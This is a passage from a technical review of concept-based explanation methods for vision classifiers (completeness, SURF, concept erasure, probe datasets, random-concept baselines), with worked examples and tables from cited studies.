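An analyst can also compute the shares for a single class by measuring completeness only on photos of that class. Yeh and colleagues did this for a network that recognises 50 kinds of animals. They had trained 70 concept directions to maximise completeness while keeping each direction close to real image patches and different from the others, and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. One of these, whose patches showed grass, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

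The method was also tested on artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shapes, only five of which determined the labels. People who looked at each method's example patches identified all five shapes with this method, compared with an average of three with ACE and just under four with PCA or k-means. Only eight people judged each method, but the correct answer was known, which is rare in this field.

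A concept can have a larger share than another but a smaller effect on the output. In a test on film reviews, Yeh and colleagues added phrases typical of a concept to each review. Phrases from one negative concept lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.10, while phrases from another lowered it only to 0.36. Yet the second concept had the larger share (0.31 against 0.28), possibly because it helped identify mildly negative reviews that the first one missed.

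### Complete sets that mean nothing

A set can be complete even if its concepts have no meaning. Suppose a layer has two activations and the set contains the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). A photo with activations (4, 3) gets concept scores of 4.8 and 4. The score of 4 equals the first activation, and solving 0.6 × 4 + 0.8a₂ = 4.8 gives the second, 3. Any two directions that aren't parallel, including random ones, would also let us recover both activations.

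Scores along 2,048 independent directions determine a layer's 2,048 activations exactly, whatever the directions represent. Fewer may be enough if the activations vary mainly along a few dimensions. Yeh and colleagues set low scores to zero, which discards some of this information but doesn't test whether the directions mean anything.

High completeness is informative only if the concept set is much smaller than the layer and people have checked what its concepts represent. Yeh and colleagues suggest that high completeness with incoherent concepts may mean the network relies on something hard to explain.

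### Problems with deletion and complex surrogates

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reviewed the faithfulness tests used for unsupervised discovery methods. Almost every method had its own test, and nobody had compared the tests with one another.

Many of these tests delete concepts in order of importance and record how much the classifier's output changes. The ACE test, for example, paints the concept's pixels grey, and the CRAFT test sets the amount of the concept to zero. Kumar and Ahuja object to deletion for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. A grey patch may leave the object's outline visible, and setting one concept to zero may alter others. Second, deletion can produce images or activations unlike any the network has encountered, and the network may respond to them erratically. Researchers have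 hidden a model's reliance on undesirable features by altering its behaviour on such inputs.

A drop in accuracy after a concept is deleted may reflect damage to the image instead of the loss of the concept. Kumar and Ahuja decided not to use deletion at all. That may be too strict, because comparing the result with that of an equal amount of random deletion corrects for some of the damage. Visser and colleagues made a similar comparison using random concepts.

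Other tests use a surrogate, a rule that computes the classifier's output from the explanation. The surrogate for completeness includes the trained network that rebuilds the activations, which had about a million parameters in Kumar and Ahuja's version. Someone given a list of concepts and importance scores can't do that calculation mentally, so a high completeness score shows that a powerful network can compute the prediction from the concepts, but a reader may not be able to.

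The surrogates in the completeness and ICE tests don't use the importance scores, so an explanation with the wrong scores would do just as well on either test. Both tests also check only one class per photo, not the classifier's full set of outputs.

### A linear test of faithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum with nothing to train:

estimated logit = sum over the class's concepts of (importance × amount in the photo)

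If stripes have an importance of 1.5 and an amount of 2, and the mane has an importance of 0.5 and an amount of 1, the estimated zebra logit is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. If the classifier's actual logit is 4, the error is 0.5. The first SURF metric averages this error over all classes and photos.

The second metric converts both sets of logits to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the classifier gives zebra, horse and lion probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.2, so the explanation assigns 20% of the probability to a different class than the classifier does. Kumar and Ahuja use both metrics because the size of logits varies between networks, while errors in the logits of unlikely classes can have little effect on the probabilities.

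SURF applies only to the final layer, where the classifier itself computes a weighted sum.

To check SURF and the two older measures, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations of known quality for a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of objects. The best possible explanation used the classifier's own final weights as concept directions and their lengths as importance scores. They then randomised the importance scores, and finally the directions as well. The table shows how often each surrogate chose the same class as the classifier.

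| Explanation | Completeness surrogate | ICE surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own weights | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random importance scores | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random scores and directions | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The completeness surrogate did far better with random concepts than with the classifier's own weights. The ICE surrogate detected random directions but not random importance scores. SURF also agreed with the classifier on 97.5% of photos when the importance scores were random, but its probability error rose from 0 to 0.862. The error rose to 0.883 when the directions were random too. A surrogate can therefore agree with the classifier on the top class and still have large errors in its other outputs.

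The 9% agreement is probably due more to a failure of training than to a flaw in Yeh and colleagues' definition of completeness, which refers to the best possible mapping from concepts to activations. A good mapping exists, because the classifier's own weights contain everything needed to compute the logits, but training didn't find it. With a different training objective, agreement was about 6% for all three explanations. Kumar and Ahuja also gave the mapping each class's concepts separately, while Yeh and colleagues used all the concepts together. Even so, a completeness score from a trained mapping can be too low because training failed, or high because a flexible network extracted information from meaningless directions.

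The perfect SURF score in the first row was guaranteed, because SURF's formula has the same form as the classifier's final layer. Nobody had checked whether the directions that received this score had any meaning. SURF therefore can't replace tests of whether people understand the concepts, and Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting both.

### How faithful the discovery methods are

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven discovery methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. CDISCO, the only one not yet described, finds directions with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA.

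| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Even the best method assigned about a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Sparse autoencoders also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, although their error on one of them, a VGG11, was 0.567.

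On a network that predicts whether a face has attributes such as glasses, only MCD, sparse autoencoders and ICE did much better than chance. On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The network's own estimates were off by about five years.

The errors arise partly because most of the methods find a class's concepts only in photos of that class. SURF then uses the zebra concepts to estimate the zebra logit for photos of pianos and airplanes, where those concepts may not work. MCD and HU-MCD do better because each of their concepts covers several directions. Kumar and Ahuja left out what the concepts don't cover, though, because nobody can interpret it.

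The comparison disadvantages some of the methods. CRAFT's importance scores measure a concept's share of the variation in the output, so multiplying them by the concept amounts need not give a logit. Kumar and Ahuja would reply that a reader then can't derive the prediction from the explanation. That is a reasonable criticism of an explanation meant to account for the output, but less so of one meant only to rank concepts. ConceptSHAP's poor result is partly due to a simplified setup, in which the researchers found 100 concepts for all classes and kept the top five for each.

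Analysts can also use SURF to choose the number of concepts, which developers have usually set arbitrarily, by adding concepts until the errors stop falling. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off as concepts were added. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved little or got worse on at least one metric, and sparse autoencoders improved at first but then fluctuated. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many.

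### Erasing concepts from activations

SURF measures how well a concept set reproduces the classifier's outputs, but not which concepts a particular prediction depends on. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales and colleagues investigate this with concept erasure, which removes a concept from a photo's activations. If the prediction changes, it depended on that concept.

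Like Moayeri and colleagues, they take concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder and map the classifier's activations into CLIP's space. They erase a concept there, then use a second map to return the activations to the classifier's space, where the final layer makes its prediction. They compare three ways of erasing a concept.

Ortho, their own method, makes the smallest change that reduces the erased concept's score to zero and leaves the other concepts' scores the same. Suppose an image has the vector (3, 4), "striped" is (1, 0) and "grass" is (0.6, 0.8), so the scores are 3 for stripes and 5 for grass. Setting the first number to zero would remove the stripes but also lower the grass score to 3.2. Ortho therefore also raises the second number to 6.25, which keeps the grass score at 0.8 × 6.25 = 5. However, there may be no real photo with a vector like (0, 6.25), so Kumar and Ahuja's second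 objection to deletion applies here too.

SpLiCE rewrites the image's vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the erased ones. Rewriting the vector can change the prediction even when no concept is erased. This happened so often with a VGG19 network that Canizales and colleagues didn't use SpLiCE on it. LEACE uses images labelled with the concept to find the smallest change to the image vectors that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

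The maps can also lose information. Canizales and colleagues used a separate linear model to measure the strength of "horns" in a group of images before and after mapping to CLIP's space and back, without erasing anything. The measured strength fell from 0.77 to 0.65 for a ResNet-18 and from 0.99 to 0.44 for the VGG19. Some of the changes they attribute to erasure in the VGG19 may therefore come from the maps.

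### Minimal sets of concepts

Erasing one concept at a time can miss concepts that matter. Suppose a classifier recognises a zebra either by its stripes or by its mane and hooves together. Erasing any one of the three leaves the prediction unchanged, so none of them would seem to matter.

Canizales and colleagues therefore look for two kinds of sets. A minimal sufficient set preserves the prediction when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased, and no smaller part of it does. In the zebra example, these sets are {stripes} and {mane, hooves}. A minimal necessary set changes the prediction when its concepts are erased together, and no smaller part of it does. These sets are {stripes, mane} and {stripes, hooves}, because each contains a concept from both sufficient sets, and erasing it removes both ways of recognising the zebra. One of their search algorithms uses this relationship to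 find both kinds of sets at once.

Strictly, a concept set is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased. With 150 concepts, testing a set of one concept would require 2¹⁴⁹ checks. To avoid this, the researchers assume monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original one. A single check with all the other concepts erased is then enough.

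They tested this assumption by adding up to ten random concepts, one by one, to sets they had already found. Depending on the classifier and the group of photos, sufficient sets remained sufficient in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, and necessary sets still changed the prediction in 72.0% to 93.9%.

Canizales and colleagues prove that their minimal necessary sets are correct even without the assumption. Their sufficient sets depend on it, and they argue that it holds in the great majority of cases. That is fair for most of the groups, but not for the one with the lowest result, which consists of satellite images of rivers that a ResNet-18 had misclassified as cropland. Restoring random concepts in that group changed the prediction in almost half of the checks, so its sets are sufficient when everything else is erased, but often not when some of it is present.

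For cars that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, one search found an average of 548 sufficient sets per photo. But in most groups of photos, ten or fewer sets were enough for each photo to have at least one that applied. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more photos than larger sets did.

Some results could help a developer. Among the truck photos that the ResNet-18 misclassified, erasing "taxi" alone changed the prediction for 55%, and erasing "van" alone changed it for 65%. Other results make little sense. The most common explanations for CLIP's recognition of cropland included "fairy" and "coal". The directions for these words evidently affected the predictions, but that doesn't mean that CLIP detected fairies or coal in the images.

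### How large a vocabulary is enough

These sets can contain only concepts from the vocabulary that Canizales and colleagues chose. They started with the roughly 13,000 most common words in the captions of MSCOCO, a large photo collection. They kept only those in a core list from WordNet, which removed words such as "the" and "in". Following Oikarinen and colleagues, they also removed near-duplicates and words too similar to a class name, which left 1,500 words.

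Searching through sets of 1,500 concepts would take too long, so a test is used to find out how many concepts are needed. The test erases all of a set's concepts from every photo and measures how often the classifier's prediction changes. If few predictions change, the classifier can make most of them without any of those concepts, so the set must be missing something the classifier uses.

They tested CLIP as a classifier on photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, ordering the words by average activation strength, ignoring sign. With the top 50 words, the share was 0.875 for LEACE but below 0.5 for Ortho and SpLiCE. With the top 150, it was at least 0.75 for all three. When they ordered the words by frequency in the captions instead, the share with 150 words was less than 0.375 for two of the methods, and reaching 0.75 took 650 words. They chose 150 words for CLIP, 300 for the ResNet-18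 networks and 200 for the VGG19 networks.

If the classifier's prediction for a photo stays the same after all 150 concepts in the vocabulary are erased, something outside the vocabulary is enough to produce it. Canizales and colleagues left such photos out of their later experiments, so when they report that a few concept sets cover every photo in a group, they mean every photo that the vocabulary could explain.

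The size test also lacks a control. CLIP's space has 512 dimensions, so erasing 150 independent directions removes 29% of them. Ordering the words by strength selects directions in which the images have large scores, so erasing them probably removes much of each image's vector, whatever the words mean. With 650 words, there are more directions than dimensions, and if they span the space, Ortho reduces every image's vector to zero, as it would with any 512 independent directions.

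The obvious control is to erase 150 random directions from the same photos. If this changed only 10% of the predictions, the 75% for the chosen words would be good evidence that the vocabulary captures something the classifier uses, but if it changed 70%, erasing the chosen words would have had little more effect than erasing random directions. The frequency ordering provides a partial control, since erasing 150 words that were more common had much less effect with two of the methods. But those words may have had weaker scores, so that erasing them removed less of each vector. A stricter control would use random directions that remove as much of each vector as the chosen words do.

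SpLiCE would need a different control, one that rebuilds the image embeddings from random vectors and measures how often the prediction stays the same. SpLiCE keeps only the sum of concept vectors, so erasing the whole vocabulary always leaves a zero vector. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the sum preserved the original prediction.

### Sufficient sets in a bottleneck model

Searching for sufficient sets in a concept bottleneck model doesn't require erasing directions. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bottleneck model that also learns relations between concepts, such as one implying or excluding another, and can use them to estimate concepts whose values are unknown.

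A greedy search can find a sufficient set of concepts for a class. It starts with an empty set and marks all concepts as unknown, then repeatedly adds the concept that does most to restore the model's performance, measured by how well the model recovers both the concepts and the class. When both measures match those of the full model, the search removes any unnecessary concepts. It is fast, but it may miss a smaller set.

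Sui and colleagues found concept sets for 166 of the 200 bird species in the CUB photo dataset, with an average of 8.4 of the 112 concepts per set. A single set that worked for all species needed 99 concepts. When they tested the species-specific sets on new photos, balanced accuracy in telling each species from all the others averaged 97.4%. However, they supplied the true values of the selected concepts, so the result doesn't include the model's errors in recognising them.

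A concept left out of a set may still influence the prediction, because the model can infer it from the others. The search for a set also uses only photos of the class being explained, so the set may not describe what distinguishes that class from others. For the California gull, the search kept only one concept, a white forehead, which is also in the set for the ivory gull.

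## How a poor concept set distorts the explanation

Analysts usually link a classifier to named concepts by running it on a probe dataset, a collection of images that people have labelled with concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that changing the probe dataset produced very different explanations, even with the same classifier and method.

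### One classifier, two probe datasets

The classifier was a ResNet-18 that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene. The probe datasets, ADE20K (about 20,000 images) and Pascal (about 10,000), are both parts of Broden. The researchers first used a linear model to predict the classifier's output from the concept labels, with a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. The table shows the concepts with the largest weights for four of the ten scenes they picked at random.

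| Scene | Explanation from ADE20K | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

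The labels available in each dataset may account for some of the difference, but not all of it, because Pascal has the label "grandstand", which appears in its explanation of car showrooms but not of hockey arenas. The images also differ. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's, and Pascal's bedroom photos tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible.

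The linear model finds labels that tend to accompany a prediction in one set of images. In Pascal, the label "dog" may accompany the prediction "corn field" even if the classifier ignores dogs. The experiment therefore shows that neither explanation depends on the classifier alone, but it doesn't establish which is closer to what the classifier computes.

Network dissection, which labels single units of a network, was also unstable. Of 123 units that responded strongly to some concept in both datasets, 60 got very different labels. One was labeled "pool table" using ADE20K and "horse" using Pascal. The researchers checked whether such units might respond to both concepts. A review copy of the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* lists 69 conflicting units instead of 60, only seven of which responded strongly to both labels. This check probably misses some cases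 because the datasets name things differently. For example, ADE20K uses the label "autobus" for a bus, and every conflicting unit labeled "bus" using Pascal scores exactly zero for "bus" in ADE20K.

For TCAV, the researchers fitted a CAV for each of 32 concepts in each dataset. The CAVs recognised their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 in ADE20K and 0.88 in Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between a concept's two CAVs, one from each dataset, was only about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in a figure). The layer has 512 activations, and two random directions in a space of that size have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09 about 95% of the time. Of the five concepts listed as examples, only "ceiling", at 0.27, falls outside that range.

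The probe dataset may not explain all of the mismatch. *FastCAV* found that CAVs for the same concept can differ considerably even when only the random images change. Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't fit two CAVs on separate halves of one dataset, which would have shown how much of the mismatch comes from the fitting. They also compared only the vectors, not the TCAV scores. They used the last layer before the linear classifier, where a single score can only be 0 or 1, so two CAVs almost at right angles could easily give opposite results.

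The supplement also describes a quick test of a probe dataset. The researchers kept the classifier's activations but retrained its final layer on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer's predictions matched the original ones on 75.7% of ADE20K images and 63.7% of Pascal images, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier tested on images like those in its training set. The researchers regard these figures as strict upper bounds on how much of the classifier an explanation from that dataset can account for. That seems too strong, because the original final layer uses the same activations and would match the predictions perfectly. The retrained layer falls short because the probe images are too few, or too unlike the training images, for it to learn the same rule. The test is still useful for choosing between probe datasets.

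### Measuring the mismatch between datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but admit that few labelled datasets are available. They also tested each method on only one classifier. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem using cases where the correct answers are known. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps a trained network, adds a layer that turns its activations into concept scores, and trains a new final classifier on those scores.

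One experiment used Elements, the artificial images of coloured and textured shapes described earlier. The task was to classify images of a single object, and the concepts were learned from different sets of images.

| Images used to learn the concepts | Similarity to the correct direction | Concept accuracy on task images | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
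| Same kind as the task images | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different patterns | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The last column shows the accuracy when the trained final classifier is replaced with the correct rule, for example that an object is a red striped square if it is red, striped and square. The trained classifier had learned to compensate for bad concept scores, so its perfect accuracy hid the problem. With the correct rule, which can't compensate, accuracy fell to 21% with the visually different patterns.

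An analyst who has no concept labels for the task images can still estimate the risk. Schmalwasser and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell the probe images from the task images by their activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the datasets is

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

When the classifier can only guess, its error rate ε is 0.5 and the distance is 0. When it is wrong 5% of the time, the distance is 1.8. According to a theorem from research on transferring models between datasets, the concept error on the task images is at most the error on the probe images, plus half this distance, plus terms that should be small or constant if the concept means the same thing in both datasets.

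The correlation between the distance and the actual change in concept error was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a comparison of Broden with the CUB bird photos, which matched concepts such as "beak" and "bill". The bird test involves only two datasets, but it supports the warning about Broden, whose everyday scenes look little like close-ups of birds.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

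An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilets and bathtubs suggests that the classifier first detects those objects and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is implausible if bathtubs are harder to recognise than bathrooms. To find out whether they are, they trained linear classifiers to recognise each concept from a ResNet-18's activations. They measured success by normalised average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank near the top by score and can be compared between rare and common concepts.

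The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the bird photos, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

Interpretable basis decomposition explains a prediction by writing it as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder. For all ten scenes checked, at least one of the top five concepts in the explanation was harder to recognise than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

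The comparison favours the classes because the scene classifier learned them from a very large training set, while some of the concepts had barely more than ten labelled examples. A low score can therefore mean that there were too few examples, not that the network lacks the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation. It is safer to treat it as a condition for trusting an explanation, because a vector that can hardly recognise bathtubs is poor evidence of whether the network uses them.

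### How many concepts people can use

Network dissection can use all of Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to find out how many concepts a reader can handle. Participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they saw in a photo. A linear explanation then turned their answers into scores for four classes, and the class with the highest score counted as their prediction of the classifier's output. Another group instead saw ten example photos per class and chose a class directly.

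| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per photo | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photos | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photos for which the correct concept labels lead to the right class, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The mistakes came from people overlooking or misjudging concepts. Concept lists also did little better than example photos, and the photos took less time.

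Longer lists made people slower and worse at recognising concepts, but not worse at predicting the output. The proposed limit of 32 concepts is therefore based largely on participants' preferences. When shown how the share of correctly explained predictions grew with the number of concepts, 82% chose a list of 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers looking for faults might accept longer lists.

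The limit applies to the list a reader sees, not to the candidates an analyst tests. Canizales and colleagues had to erase at least 150 words to change most of a classifier's predictions, so an analyst who tested only 32 candidates could miss much of what affects the predictions.

### One rule, five concept sets

An invented example shows how the choice of concepts changes the credit each one gets. Suppose a classifier gives a zebra score of 2 to photos with stripes and 0 to all others. The analyst has 100 photos, and 50 have stripes. Grass appears in 40 of the photos with stripes and 10 of those without. The stripes are visible on the animal's legs in 10 photos, and 30 of the photos without stripes show spotted animals. The analyst fits a linear model that predicts the score from the concept labels, this time without a penalty.

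| Concept set | Weights |
|---|---|
| Stripes, grass | stripes 2, grass 0 |
| Grass | grass 1.2 |
| Stripes, striped coat | any two weights that add up to 2 |
| Patterned coat | patterned coat 1.25 |
| Striped legs | striped legs 1.11 |

The concept set in the second row omits stripes, so the explanation credits grass instead. The average score is 40 × 2 / 50 = 1.6 for photos with grass and 10 × 2 / 50 = 0.4 for photos without it, a difference of 1.2. The analyst can't tell from the result that anything is wrong, and more photos of the same kind would make the weight more precise without correcting it. "Plaything" and "road" may have entered the hockey arena explanation in this way. TCAV scores each concept separately, so leaving out stripes wouldn't change the score for grass. But TCAV could still wrongly credit grass if the example photos for grass often show striped animals.

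*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that methods relying on labelled concepts can't reveal unexpected ones. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in TEXTER. If the right description is missing from its list, TEXTER still returns the three closest descriptions it has. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest treating low similarities across the whole list, or an unstable ranking, as signs that the list needs more entries.

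The third row contains near-duplicates. If "stripes" and "striped coat" have the same labels in every photo, weights of 2 and 0 fit the scores as well as 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. A penalty on the squares of the weights would favour an equal split. The penalty that Ramaswamy and colleagues used adds up the absolute values, which rules out 5 and −3 but gives the same total for 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1. With an equal split, an unrelated concept with a weight of 1.5 would rank above both, even though stripes matter more, with a combined weight of 2.

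Methods that score concepts separately don't split credit between duplicates, but the duplicates still take up space in a short list. For a photo of a person, TEXTER's three descriptions were "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". Filters such as the one in label-free bottleneck models remove phrases with similar meanings, but not concepts that appear together. "Ice rink" and "scoreboard" mean different things, yet they could have almost the same labels in a dataset where both appear mainly in hockey arenas.

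"Patterned coat" is too broad. It covers 80 photos, but only the 50 with stripes score 2 and the other 30 score 0, so the average for the concept is 100 / 80 = 1.25. The photos outside the concept also score 0, so a reader would conclude that spots raise the zebra score too. "Striped legs" is too narrow. The ten photos that show them score 2, but the other 90 include 40 that have stripes elsewhere and also score 2, so those 90 average 80 / 90 = 0.89. The difference of 1.11 understates the effect of stripes, which is 2, and wrongly suggests that stripes on the legs matter more than stripes elsewhere.

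The right size for a concept set depends on which classes the explanation has to distinguish. In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) give the example of an albatross and a penguin. "Sailing through the air" helps tell them apart, but "is a seabird" doesn't, because it fits both. "Is a seabird" could still help distinguish an albatross from an eagle.

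### Irrelevant concepts near the top of the list

A larger concept set is less likely to omit a relevant concept, but it also gives irrelevant concepts more chances to rank high. Suppose each irrelevant concept has a 1% chance of outscoring the best relevant one by accident, independently of the others. With 20 irrelevant concepts, the chance that an irrelevant concept ranks first is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. With 130 it is 73%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain.

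In one explanation that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined, the five most important concepts for "physics lab" were computer, machine, monitor, bicycle and sewing machine. The scene had a normalised average precision of 17.1%, compared with 1.7% for "bicycle" and 1.5% for "sewing machine". The vectors for these two concepts hardly detected them, so whatever they contributed to the prediction probably had little to do with bicycles or sewing machines. Removing concepts that are hard to recognise would have excluded both, along with "machine" and "monitor".

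Kuroki and Yamasaki list the choice of concept set among the limitations of CE-FAM, which also estimates how much each concept contributes to a prediction. A very large set makes the method more sensitive to noise from irrelevant concepts, so they recommend a set that is both necessary and sufficient, but they give no procedure for finding one. Yamauchi and colleagues describe the same trade-off for TEXTER, where a longer list of descriptions improves coverage but adds noise. CE-FAM also depends on CLIP, which tends to respond to whatever is most prominent in an image, so it can miss a fine detail even when the concept set includes it.

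An analyst can check a suspicious concept by changing the image. Kuroki and Yamasaki examined a photo of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, that a ResNet-50 had labelled "goldfinch". CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". When they covered the yellow regions, the classifier switched to the correct label, which is good evidence that "yellow" belonged in the explanation of that photo. But covering part of an image can have side effects, and Kuroki and Yamasaki acknowledge that they have no quantitative way to validate the contributions in general.

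### Random words that classify as well as meaningful ones

Accuracy hardly changed when Oikarinen and colleagues left out their filters. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, found that accuracy can stay high even with meaningless concepts. They used CLIP to score bird photos against phrases and trained a linear classifier to identify the species from the scores alone. With 512 phrases, random combinations of one to five English words worked as well as descriptions written by GPT-3. Accuracy changed little with 256 random phrases but dropped sharply with 64.

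Yan and colleagues' explanation is the same as for complete but meaningless concept sets. The version of CLIP they used represents an image as 512 numbers, and the vectors for 512 random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions, so the image's scores on those phrases preserve almost all the information in the original numbers. To test this, they tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". The vectors for these phrases resemble one another, so a large set of them preserves less information than a large set of random phrases. With few phrases, though, the wing phrases did better, presumably because they at least describe birds.

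Accuracy is therefore more informative when the concept set is small. Yan and colleagues searched GPT-3's descriptions for an effective set and reached 60.3% accuracy on 200 bird species with 32 phrases, while LaBo needed 200 phrases to reach 60.9%. But the phrases in a small, accurate set can still be misleading. The search first learns useful directions from the species labels, then names each one with the nearest available phrase, which may not describe what the direction responds to.

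*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for a different use of phrases. CLIP can classify a photo without further training by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a waffle". Earlier researchers had improved its accuracy by adding details from GPT-3, such as "which has a round shape", and averaging over several captions per class. Roth and colleagues replaced these details with random words and strings of characters. The figures are averages over eight datasets.

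| Captions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.34% |
| Class name with GPT-3's details | 58.56% |
| Class name with random words and characters | 58.57% |

This result doesn't show that random strings can replace a concept set, because every caption still contained the class name. The gain seems to come mostly from averaging over variations of the same caption. When Roth and colleagues used only the best-matching detail instead of the average, accuracy fell, although a good description should have helped most in that case. But adding the details to the random strings and a general category such as "food" raised accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%.

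Ma and colleagues later designed a test that removes the averaging effect. Only one caption includes the class name, and the other phrases appear without it, for example "crispy brown crust" for an apple pie. In this test, random strings don't improve accuracy, but well-chosen descriptions do. For each photo, their method finds the classes that CLIP ranks as most likely and picks phrases that match a few example images of one class better than those of the others. With at most five phrases per class, accuracy on the bird photos was 53.8%, compared with 51.8% for up to 13 phrases assigned by the language model. On ImageNet, it was 62.6% compared with 62.0%.

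Meaningful descriptions can help, but the gains are small and appear only when the test rules out other explanations. The method also chooses phrases by how CLIP responds to them, so it could choose a phrase that CLIP matches to the right images for the wrong reason.

### Why accuracy can't identify the right concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues confirmed the random-word result for post-hoc bottleneck models by replacing the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the original network. Models with concepts from Broden, ConceptNet or a GPT model were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

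Schmalwasser and colleagues add that recovering the original activations can take far fewer scores than there are activations. Suppose a layer has three activations, but in real photos the third always equals the sum of the first two. A photo with activations (1, 2, 3) scores 3 along the direction (2, −1, 1) and 6 along (1, 1, 1). In this layer, the first score is always three times the first activation, and the second score is always twice the third. The two scores therefore give a first activation of 1, a third of 3 and, by subtraction, a second of 2, even though neither direction represents a meaningful concept.

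If the activations vary along only m independent directions, m random scores can recover them exactly. Real activations are more likely to lie near a curved surface than in a flat subspace. For that case, the researchers cite a theorem in which the number of scores needed grows linearly with the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with the number of activations. A concept set can therefore be much smaller than the layer and still preserve most of the layer's information.

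Several sets of meaningful concepts can each be enough to classify the same data accurately. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes an artificial task with 15 possible yes-or-no concepts, where a model needs at least three of them to classify the data. Seven combinations allow accurate classification. Someone who finds one of these combinations has a valid way to do the task, but no evidence that an existing classifier does it the same way.

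### Wrong labels that mislead and wrong labels that cancel out

Many recent methods avoid probe datasets by having a vision-language model label the task images. This removes the mismatch between datasets but introduces labelling errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the harm depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number.

Suppose that of 100 photos, 20 show a boat on water, 20 show water without a boat, and 60 show neither. Labeller A marks "boat" whenever there is water, which gets 20 photos wrong. A linear model trained on these labels learns the direction for water. Labeller B also gets about 20 photos wrong, but at random, so the average label is 0.8 for photos with a boat and 0.2 for photos without one, whether or not they show water. A linear model trained on B's labels still learns the direction for boats, only more weakly.

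Schmalwasser and colleagues express the condition for learning the correct concept as

E[δ(x) · fⱼ(x)] = 0 for every activation j

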